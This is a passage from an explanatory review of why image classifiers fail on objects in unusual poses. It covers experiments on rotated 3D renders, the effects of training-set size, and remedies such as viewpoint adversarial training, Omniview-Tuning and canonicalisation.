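Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, tested rotations in all directions. They trained a network to tell apart 50 3D models of one kind, such as airplanes. The training renders showed between 10 and 40 of the models in every orientation and the rest in only a narrow range. In most versions of the experiment, the restricted models could turn fully around one axis but no more than about 14 degrees either way around the other two, which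 covers roughly 0.5% of all combinations of the three angles. The researchers then tested the network on these models in the other 99.5%.

The networks recognised airplanes they had seen only in a restricted range of orientations when these appeared in some new ones, and they did better when they had seen more other airplanes from all sides. But this improvement appeared only for orientations that amount to in-plane rotations of a familiar view. Convolutional networks and transformers behaved alike. Halving the number of images gave similar results, so more images of the same orientations would probably not have helped.

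To predict which orientations a network can handle, Cooper and colleagues use the fact that any change of orientation amounts to one turn about one axis. For each new orientation $\theta$, they compare it with the training orientations $\theta_s$ of the restricted airplanes and calculate

$$A(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s} \left(1 - \frac{\phi}{\pi}\right), \qquad E(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s} \left|c^\top e\right|$$

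Here $\phi$ is the angle of the turn in radians, $e$ is the direction of its axis, and $c$ is the direction the camera points. $A$ is high if the new orientation is a small turn away from a training orientation, and $E$ is high if the turn is in-plane. Another term compares outlines, because an airplane's outline is much the same from above and below.

Suppose the training renders show an airplane only upright and from the side. If it rotates 180 degrees like a clock hand, so that it is upside down, $A$ is 0, but $E$ is 1 because the rotation axis points along the camera's line of sight. If it turns 90 degrees to face the camera, $A$ is 0.5 and $E$ is 0. A rule based only on the size of the turn would predict better recognition of the head-on view, but the networks' pattern of success suggests they would recognise the upside-down view better.

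Networks can also recognise in-plane rotations of a familiar view, at least if they have trained on other objects in every orientation, so the claim that they recognise objects only near their training poses is too strong. ImageNet networks have mostly not trained on such objects, which may be why Abbas and Deny found that in-plane rotation was nearly as hard for most of them as out-of-plane rotation.

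### Thirty-eight networks and 17 objects

Abbas and Deny's experiment is useful for testing pose bias because the networks they tested had been trained on very different numbers of images. Their image set, ObjectPose, contains 17 objects, including an airliner, a cannon, a tank, a forklift, a park bench and a shopping cart. They rotated each object about three axes, one at a time, in steps of 2 degrees, and rendered each pose on three backgrounds. This gives 17 × 3 × 180 × 3, or 27,540 images.

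Abbas and Deny state that ObjectPose contains 27,540 images, but this seems to include the 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright that they used as the comparison set. Without them, 25,857 images of unusual poses remain. The researchers left out rotations that don't produce unusual poses. For example, they pitched a truck and rolled it from two starting positions, but didn't turn it about its vertical axis. The objects stayed centred and at a fixed distance, unlike in Alcorn and colleagues' random sampling.

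Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, by an average of 29.5 points. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the larger of two Noisy Student networks to 45.5 points for the weakest network. Abbas and Deny's 2023 AAAI conference paper gives the same figures.

#### Why 90 degrees is the hardest angle

For all networks, accuracy on the out-of-plane rotations was lowest when the object had turned by about 90 degrees. If errors simply became more common with distance from the training poses, accuracy should be lowest at 180 degrees.

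The object's outline may explain this result. If a bus faces the camera and pitches forward by 180 degrees, the camera sees its back upside down. Apart from perspective, the outline is the same but flipped. After 90 degrees, the camera sees the roof, which has a different outline and few of the features that mark the front of a bus. This agrees with Cooper and colleagues' finding that the outline matters as well as the angle. Pose bias is consistent with the result only if "close to a training pose" means that the pictures look alike, not that the angles are similar.

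Some views at 90 degrees may also contain less information. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. But missing information probably explains few of the errors, because people did well on similar images.

#### The effect of more training images

The networks trained on more images generally coped better with unusual poses:

| Training images | Networks | Parameters per network | Accuracy on unusual poses |
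|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million (ImageNet) | 15 | 22 to 307 million | Low, in a tight cluster |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 13 | 25 to 350 million | Higher |
| 300 million (Noisy Student) | 2 | 66 and 480 million | Highest for the larger network; the smaller is level with many trained on 14 million |
| 400 million (CLIP) | 3 | 25 to 86 million | Lower than the number of images would suggest |
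| 3.6 billion (SWAG) | 3 | 305 to 645 million | High, but no better than the larger Noisy Student network |

Two other networks had been trained on 64 million images. A network's size is its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training.

Pose bias offers a simple explanation for this trend. Suppose that one bus photograph in 10,000 shows the bus on its side or roof. ImageNet, with 1,300 photographs of school buses, would probably have none of these (the expected number is 0.13). A set of 300 million photographs with the same proportion of buses would have about 300,000 bus photographs, including 30 of overturned buses. A set of 3.6 billion would have about 370 photographs of overturned buses. The larger sets are just as biased, because the share of overturned buses is the same, but they contain at least a few examples that a network can learn from.

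Nobody has shown that this is what happened, though. A set that is 300 times as large also contains more bus designs, more kinds of weather and more buses half hidden behind trees, any of which could help a network recognise a bus in an unusual pose. Even training on more images of upright buses might make it better at recognising a bus from a wheel and a strip of yellow paint. Isolating the effect of pose would require comparing two large sets that differ only in the poses they contain.

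The evidence for the largest training sets also comes from few networks. Besides CLIP, only five were trained on 300 million images or more, and they belong to two families. SWAG was trained on twelve times as many images as Noisy Student but did no better. Abbas and Deny suggest that Noisy Student's training method made up the difference by randomly rotating and slanting the images. Such changes teach a network about in-plane rotation but can't add views missing from the photographs, such as the underside of a bus.

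#### Why CLIP is an exception

CLIP's accuracy dropped more than one would expect from a model trained on 400 million images. Abbas and Deny note that it was the only one of the very large-scale models not fine-tuned on ImageNet, meaning it had no final round of training on the classes used in the test. CLIP instead compares the picture with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a forklift", and chooses the best match.

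Part of the problem may lie in the sentences that CLIP compares with each image. Abbas and Deny tried 12 sentences that mention the pose, with words such as "flipped", "rotated" or "upside-down". These gave slightly better results on unusual poses than 80 general-purpose sentences, but worse results on upright objects. CLIP's features therefore contain some information about tilted objects that the general-purpose sentences miss.

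The size of the networks may matter as much as the fine-tuning. The three CLIP models have between 25 and 86 million parameters. The smaller Noisy Student network has 66 million, and it also gained little from its 300 million images, even though, unlike them, it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. The larger Noisy Student network and all the SWAG networks have more than 300 million parameters. Size alone isn't enough, since a 307-million-parameter transformer trained only on ImageNet fell in the low cluster. A network seems to need both many images and enough parameters to learn from them, and the CLIP models may have been too small.

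#### Rotation and size together

Abbas and Deny also tested shrinking and rotation together. They put the objects on a grey background and moved them away from the camera until the two researchers could barely recognise them. Shrinking upright objects severely reduced the accuracy of most networks but hardly affected the best ones. Shrinking the objects and rotating them about all three axes lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points compared with ordinary poses. The best network, the larger Noisy Student, still labelled 75% correctly.

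A simple product predicts these results well for most of the networks:

$$P(\text{correct when rotated and shrunk}) = P(\text{correct when rotated}) \times P(\text{correct when shrunk})$$

The rule assumes that failures caused by different changes are independent. For example, if a network is right on 85% of rotated objects and 88% of shrunken ones, the rule predicts 75% for objects that are both rotated and shrunken. If the rule also held for more changes, five that each reduced accuracy to 90% on their own would together reduce it to 59%.

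The rule can't be exactly right, because it counts errors on upright objects twice. If neither change did any harm, a network with 93% accuracy on upright objects, such as ResNet-50, should still score 93%, but the rule predicts 86%. There is also a bias in the other direction when the same objects are hard to recognise both rotated and shrunken. If a network scores 100% on half of the objects under either change and 50% on the rest, its average is 75% for each change. The rule then predicts 56% for both changes together, but the true average would be 62.5% even if the rule held for every object separately. Such errors can cancel out, so a good fit doesn't establish that the changes act independently.

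The result helps explain why Inception-v3 did so much worse on the poses Alcorn and colleagues sampled, which also varied in distance and position, than any network did on ObjectPose. Pose bias may also contribute to errors on small objects, since photographers tend to fill the frame with their subject.

### Measurements on newer image encoders

Many current systems use an image encoder, a pretrained network that turns a picture into features for other programs to use. Researchers have tested recent encoders on changes of viewpoint, but they have usually measured how the features change rather than whether a network can classify the object correctly.

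*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven encoders on marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. The images showed everyday things such as sofas, toilets and toy cows from angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The researchers stored small patches of the images from certain reference angles with their correct labels. They then labeled each patch from other angles using the 30 stored patches with the most similar features. The score is the average overlap between the marked area and the true one, out of 100.

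| Encoder | References at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Reference at 0° only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 3.6 |
| DINO | 78.2 | 68.6 | 9.6 |
| DINOv2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 3.5 |
| CLIP | 75.5 | 70.1 | 5.4 |
| TIPS | 66.7 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 65.3 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 8.3 |

With a single reference angle, the scores fell most over the first few steps away from it and then levelled off. Some of the initial fall probably occurred because the starting score was measured on the stored views themselves, where an encoder can match a patch with itself. The fall may therefore overstate how fragile the encoders are to small changes of viewpoint. TIPS was the only encoder whose relative score dropped by more than 10% in one 15-degree step.

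The encoders' scores differ widely, and the amount of training data doesn't obviously explain their ranking. Lilova and colleagues think the DINO family benefits from being trained to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture. However, the test is weak evidence about unusual poses, because the camera moves around objects that mostly stay in their ordinary positions. The test also supplies labelled examples of the right classes, so a good score doesn't mean an encoder could name a sofa on its back.

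In *PoseBench*, which covers rotation more fully, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested 31 encoders on 125 objects, from small machine parts to household goods. They rendered each object in 162 known orientations, ranked the renders by how similar their features were to those of another picture of the object, and checked whether the top-ranked renders showed orientations similar to the picture's. The features of all the model families reflected pose to some degree, though none of the training methods directly requires this. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. On real photographs, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters beat a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion.

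A high score here means that the features preserve the pose, which is nearly the opposite of the invariance that Madan and colleagues consider helpful for naming objects. An encoder could score well by representing both the object and its pose, or mostly the pose. The results on renders do fit Madan and colleagues' account, because the pose was clearest in the middle layers, as expected if later layers discard it in favour of the object's identity. With real photographs, the clearest layer was deeper, so this pattern isn't fixed. Yeasmin and colleagues chose their objects for research on pose estimation, and their results don't show whether the same encoders could identify those objects in every orientation.

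### Errors that pose bias doesn't explain

Madan, Pfister and colleagues searched within the training range and found that networks also make errors in poses that are well represented in their training images, so pose bias can't be the cause of those errors. Hamdi and Ghanem's maps also contain isolated failures among views of upright chairs and teapots.

The networks are therefore fragile, but fragility alone can't explain the overall pattern. In Abbas and Deny's study, they did very well on objects tilted by up to 10 degrees and much worse beyond that. A fragile network with no pose bias should have done almost as badly on the small tilts as on the larger ones. The choice of objects did favour the small tilts for ResNet-50, but less directly for the other 37 networks. Most plausibly, the training poses determine where errors are common, and fragility causes some errors in every range of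 poses. This would also fit Alcorn and colleagues' finding that small turns caused errors, since most of their starting poses were probably unusual already.

Inception-v3's success with soccer balls is no evidence for or against pose bias, because a network could learn to recognize a ball in every orientation from seeing it in just one. A better test object would be one that looks different from different sides but is photographed at all angles, such as a shoe or a bunch of keys.

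Alcorn and colleagues' figures for individual objects allow a rough comparison between accuracy and the variety of poses in photographs. Vehicles, which people nearly always photograph on their wheels, did worse than the other objects, and the cell phone, which people hold at many angles, did better than most. But the network hardly ever recognised jeans, which are photographed folded, hanging and worn. The umbrella had the highest accuracy, but this may be because it is nearly symmetrical around its handle and so, like the ball, looks similar in many poses. With one 3D model per class, these few cases can't show whether pose bias explains the errors. Someone could test this by counting the poses in each class's training photographs and checking whether classes with more varied poses have fewer errors.

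## Training on more poses as a test of the explanation

If networks fail because their training photographs lack certain poses, adding those poses should remove the failures, and the improvement should extend to new objects of the same classes. If a network trains on one school bus from every side and then recognises only that bus, it has memorised the bus instead of learning how school buses look from those sides.

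### Retraining AlexNet on 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and set 50 aside for validation. They added the remaining 39,000 renders to ImageNet's training photographs and retrained the network. Then they tested it on a million random poses of each object, and on random poses of seven new 3D models from the same classes.

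| Median over the objects | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on the seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with confidence of at least 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with confidence of at least 0.7, new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The retrained network's 6.7% error rate means that it labelled about 93% of random poses correctly, even though many of them show the object far away or partly outside the frame. Most of these pictures must therefore contain enough information to tell the 30 objects apart. Telling them apart is easier than recognising school buses in general, because a patch of yellow paint may be enough to identify the bus if few of the other objects are yellow.

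Accuracy on the new objects rose only from 0.19% to 10.8%. The design of the experiment made it hard for the network to generalise, so this result is weak evidence against pose bias.

Alcorn and colleagues gave the renders 30 new labels, one per object, instead of the ordinary ImageNet labels, and counted either the old or the new label as correct in the test. Nothing in the training connected an overturned school bus with the photographs labelled "school bus", and if anything, the network had to learn to distinguish them.

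All the renders also had the same grey background. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network may have used it to separate the new classes from the old ones. A network that did this and then picked one of the 30 new labels at random would be right 3.3% of the time on a new object, nearly a third of the accuracy the actual network achieved.

Each class had only one 3D model, so the network could not learn what different school buses have in common when seen from below. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, trained networks on at least ten airplanes shown in every orientation. Alcorn and colleagues expected that many more objects would help, but good 3D models were expensive and no suitable public collection existed at the time.

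The seven new objects may differ from the 30 in other ways. Before retraining, AlexNet had seen none of the 3D models in either group, yet it made confident errors on 87.8% of the poses in one group and 48.2% in the other.

Alcorn and colleagues call their method adversarial training, a term that usually means finding new failures of a network as it learns and training it on them. They used a fixed set of images that had fooled a different network, so their method is closer to ordinary data augmentation. The retrained AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet, about what AlexNet usually scores, so the training did not obviously reduce its accuracy on photographs.

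### What flipping and rotating photographs cannot add

An easier way to vary a training set is to randomly flip, rotate, crop or recolour each photograph and keep its label. This can add in-plane rotations, but not views of an object from another side.

The geometry shows why. Suppose that a bus faces the camera, with x pointing to the right of the picture, y up and z towards the camera. Ignoring perspective, a point on the bus appears in the picture at $(x, y)$, whatever its $z$. If the picture turns in its own plane by an angle $a$, the point's new horizontal position is

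$$x' = x\cos a - y\sin a$$

If the bus yaws by $a$ instead, the position is

$$x' = x\cos a + z\sin a$$

The first formula uses only numbers in the photograph, but the second needs $z$, which a photograph doesn't record. Suppose one point on the windscreen is at $(0, 1, 3)$ and another on the rear window is at $(0, 1, -3)$. From the front, both lie on the same line of sight, so the photograph shows only the windscreen. After a yaw of 90 degrees, they are at $x' = 3$ and $x' = -3$, with the whole side of the bus between them. Even if a program could estimate the depth of every visible point, it would have no colours for the side, which isn't in the photograph.

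Alcorn and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Engstrom and others, who fooled networks by rotating and shifting flat pictures. Alcorn and colleagues write that such changes don't reveal poses like a flipped-over school bus. A bus lying on its side with its underside towards the camera would be a better example, because turning a photograph of a bus upside down does produce a bus on its roof, seen from the same side.

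Augmentation doesn't fully solve in-plane rotation either. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites results for a ResNet-50 trained on rotated copies of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The network recognised 80.2% of upright test pictures and 74.1% of pictures rotated by a random multiple of 45 degrees.

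### Searching for hard viewpoints during training

New views of an object have to come from a 3D model or from photographs taken from several sides. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used 1,000 synthetic 3D objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. For each object they built a NeRF, the kind of renderer that ViewFool uses, and then solved a problem with two nested parts:

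$$\min_{W} \sum_i \max_{p_i} \left( \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i)\right] + \lambda H(p_i) \right)$$

The inner part is ViewFool's search for a broad distribution $p_i$ of viewpoints from which the classifier mislabels object $i$. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters $W$ to lower its loss on those viewpoints. As the classifier improves, the search has to find new failures.

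ViewFool uses a single bell curve for each camera parameter. If a classifier fails on a chair seen from the far left and the far right but not from in between, a single curve can either cover one side or stretch across the middle and waste samples there. A classifier trained only on views from the left may still fail on the right. Ruan and colleagues replaced the single curve with a mixture of 15, which can cover several separate regions.

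Running the full search for every object in every round of training would take too long, so they ran it only in the first round. In each later round, they updated the distribution for one object per class. They had noticed that objects of the same class, such as four sofas, tend to fail from similar viewpoints, so half the time they rendered an object from viewpoints found for another object of its class. The training used one render for every 32 ImageNet photographs.

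In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the study, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that the new search is 160 times as fast as ViewFool. Even so, they later reported that training a ResNet-50 this way takes about 400 hours on a graphics card.

#### Results on new objects

The table gives accuracy on photographs of the 100 classes and on failing viewpoints of the objects held out for testing. Ruan and colleagues appear to have searched for failing viewpoints separately for each trained network, so the accuracy on those viewpoints is close to a worst case.

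| Training data | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, failing viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, failing viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renders from common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renders from random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus failing viewpoints, one bell curve | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
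| Plus failing viewpoints, mixture of 15 | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The second row is a control. Training on renders from common viewpoints, which adds no unusual views, raised accuracy by 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for the transformer, so some of the benefit comes from extra training on renders. The unusual viewpoints account for the remaining 40 and 37 points. This is strong evidence for pose bias, because the test objects were new and the networks' architecture didn't change. Accuracy on photographs barely fell.

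Most of the further gain over random viewpoints came from searching for failures. The mixture scored only about a point higher than the single bell curve, which is weak evidence that it works better, because the test used one object per class.

The extended version attributes the poor result of Alcorn and colleagues to their use of traditional adversarial training. The third row of the table suggests otherwise, because training on random viewpoints, with no search, more than tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on new objects. That training was close to what Alcorn and colleagues did, but it used nine objects per class instead of one and the ordinary class labels. These two differences are a likelier explanation for the poor result, although the networks and the range of poses also differed.

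Ruan and colleagues also report that their trained transformer scored 75.5% on ImageNet-V+, a larger successor to ImageNet-V, while none of 40 standard networks exceeded 29.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the transformer had probably trained on nine tenths of the objects in ImageNet-V+. The benchmark shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes, apparently the same objects used to make the training set.

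#### Results on photographs

The gains shrink on real photographs. Ruan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on several existing collections, without further training:

| Test set | Photographs only | Plus random viewpoints | Plus failing viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRO (objects photographed from all around) | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| CO3D (videos filmed in a circle around an object) | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
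| ObjectNet (household objects in random rotations) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% |

The network improved by 1.5 points on ObjectNet. It improved by just as much on ImageNet-R, which tests changes of style, so the ObjectNet gain may have nothing to do with pose. MIRO is the exception, with a gain of 8.5 points. Its pictures cover a wider range of viewpoints than those of CO3D, but it has only 120 objects in 12 classes.

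If missing poses cause most of the errors on ObjectNet, training on them should have helped more than this. But 900 synthetic objects are a small sample of the world's chairs and buses. The NeRFs came from images taken from the upper hemisphere (above the middle of the object), while ObjectNet's workers also photographed objects lying on their backs or sides. The result is compatible with pose bias but doesn't add much support for it.

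### Retraining vision-language encoders

In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a much larger scale to models such as CLIP. They assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. More than half are renders, 100 for each of 24,495 3D models, and the rest are frames from videos of real objects.

An existing model wrote the captions, but it also misidentified objects from odd angles. In one view it described a couch as a bed. The researchers therefore included the correct category in each request for a caption.

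Training on pictures and captions alone only indirectly teaches an encoder that two views show the same object. Omniview-Tuning adds a term that pulls the views together directly. If $z_{ij}$ is the encoder's output for view $j$ of object $i$, and $c_i$ is a weighted average over all views of that object, the loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij}, c_i)$$

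Here $d$ is a distance and $O_i$ contains the five views farthest from the average. The method pulls in only these outliers to help preserve most of what the encoder has learned. For the same reason, it trains a small set of added parameters (6.6 million for a CLIP model with 151 million in total) and leaves the original ones fixed.

Training a large CLIP model on the new pictures and captions alone raised its average accuracy on four viewpoint benchmarks from 53.4% to 56.0%. With the added parameters and the term that pulls views together, accuracy reached 62.3%. The training pictures were the same in both cases, so the result depends on how a network uses varied poses as well as on having them in the training data.

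The choice of outliers mattered much less. For a smaller model, picking the views at random gave 51.5%, compared with 52.6% for picking the five farthest. In the 2023 study, by contrast, searching for failures had a large benefit. But the tests differed, since the 2023 study attacked each network separately, while these benchmarks use the same pictures for every network.

#### Gains and losses by benchmark

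The averages hide large differences. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for three models, two from the OpenCLIP project and one from MetaCLIP, which are both later versions of CLIP:

| Test set | OpenCLIP, small | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% → 61.9% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
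| OOD-CV, pose group | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

The largest gains are on ImageNet-V+, whose objects apparently also appear in some of the training pictures. On the two sets of photographs, OOD-CV and MIRO, both OpenCLIP models improved by 2 to 8 points, while the large MetaCLIP model got slightly worse.

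After tuning, the small model lost nearly 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, which is hard to reconcile with Ruan and colleagues' statement that tuning largely preserves the models' original performance. The good results on ImageNet are weak evidence that tuning preserved performance, because the tuning data included ImageNet's training photographs.

They also put a tuned encoder into LLaVA, a chat model that describes pictures. On ImageNet-V+, the share of descriptions that matched the correct category rose from 32.1% to 41.0%. On photographs of objects in unfamiliar poses, it rose only from 58.7% to 59.1%.

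### Changing the picture instead of the network

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to turn the object back into a canonical pose before classifying it. Singhal and colleagues use a generator called TRELLIS to build a 3D model of the object from a single picture. They then render the model from 60 viewpoints, select the view that looks most typical, and pass it to the classifier.

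To judge how typical a view $x$ is, the method calculates an "energy", which is lower for more typical pictures:

$$E(x) = \gamma_1 E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) + \gamma_2 E_{\text{diff}}(x)$$

The first term is low when CLIP scores one label much higher than the rest. The second uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to the view and measures how well Stable Diffusion separates the noise from the picture, which it does better for familiar kinds of images. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the two terms.

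Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 14,789 objects from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models. For each object, they ranked 36 views by the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Accuracy rose from 12% to 62% on the worst-ranked views but fell somewhat on good views.

Much of this 50-point gain comes from starting with the worst of 36 views, since almost any other view will be better. Another comparison confirms this. Picking one of the 60 generated views at random already gave 56.2% accuracy on the worst-ranked inputs, and selecting the most typical view added only about 5 points. TRELLIS was also trained on Objaverse, so its training data may have included views of some test objects from all sides.

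The test on CO3D videos shows the same effect. The researchers selected frames in which the classifier had little confidence in the correct label, although it was confident in another frame of the same video.

| Picture given to the classifier | Accuracy, frames with confidence below 0.3 | Accuracy, frames with confidence below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Frame rotated at random in its plane | 38.8% | 46.6% |
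| Generated 3D model, always from the same angle | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| Generated 3D model, most typical view | 49.5% | 55.3% |

A random in-plane rotation shows no new surface and usually makes a photograph less ordinary, yet it corrected about a third of the failures in the first column. Poses missing from the training data can't easily explain those failures. They look more like the isolated failures that Hamdi and Ghanem found among correctly classified views, where a small change in any direction can restore the right answer. Singhal and colleagues mention this possibility. They also mention that rotating a picture taken from steeply above may resemble walking around the object.

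Canonicalisation also has drawbacks. The in-plane version sometimes rotated ImageNet photographs that were already upright, and accuracy on upright photographs fell from 73.3% to 64.4% for ResNet-50, from 79.4% to 72.7% for a transformer and from 77.1% to 75.2% for CLIP. On rotated photographs, accuracy rose by 13, 12 and 7 points respectively. The 3D version takes about 13 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, which is far too slow for a self-driving car.

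### Data, training objectives and 3D information

Alcorn and colleagues proposed training on rendered images to offset biased data, and building 3D information into the networks. The later experiments support the first remedy more directly. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, both ordinary 2D architectures, learned to recognise new objects from many viewpoints that had previously caused failures, with no change to their design, so the lack of unusual views in the training data must have caused at least part of the problem.

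A network's design may still affect how much it gains from the same data. After the same adversarial training, the transformer labelled 83% of the failing viewpoints correctly and ResNet-50 60%, which Ruan and colleagues suggest may be due to the transformer's structure. But the transformer was also 7 percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

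Building tolerance for rotation into the architecture works for in-plane rotation, because a network can calculate what a picture will look like after it is turned. It fails for out-of-plane rotation, as augmentation does, because the hidden surfaces are missing from the input. A network has to learn from data what the far side of a bus looks like. Even TRELLIS, which represents objects in 3D, fills in the missing sides from what it learned from other 3D models. Canonicalisation therefore moves the need for varied views from the classifier to the generator.

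To test the suggestion about 3D information, researchers would have to train two networks on the same pictures, one with a built-in 3D representation and one without, and compare them on new objects. None of the studies in this section did this. The studies since Alcorn and colleagues also largely omitted cases like the overturned bus, because they rendered their training and test objects mostly from the upper hemisphere, where the underside is rarely, if ever, visible. Public collections such as Objaverse now contain tens of thousands of labelled 3D models, so the cost of acquiring objects no longer prevents a larger version of Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, with many models per class, ordinary labels and every orientation.
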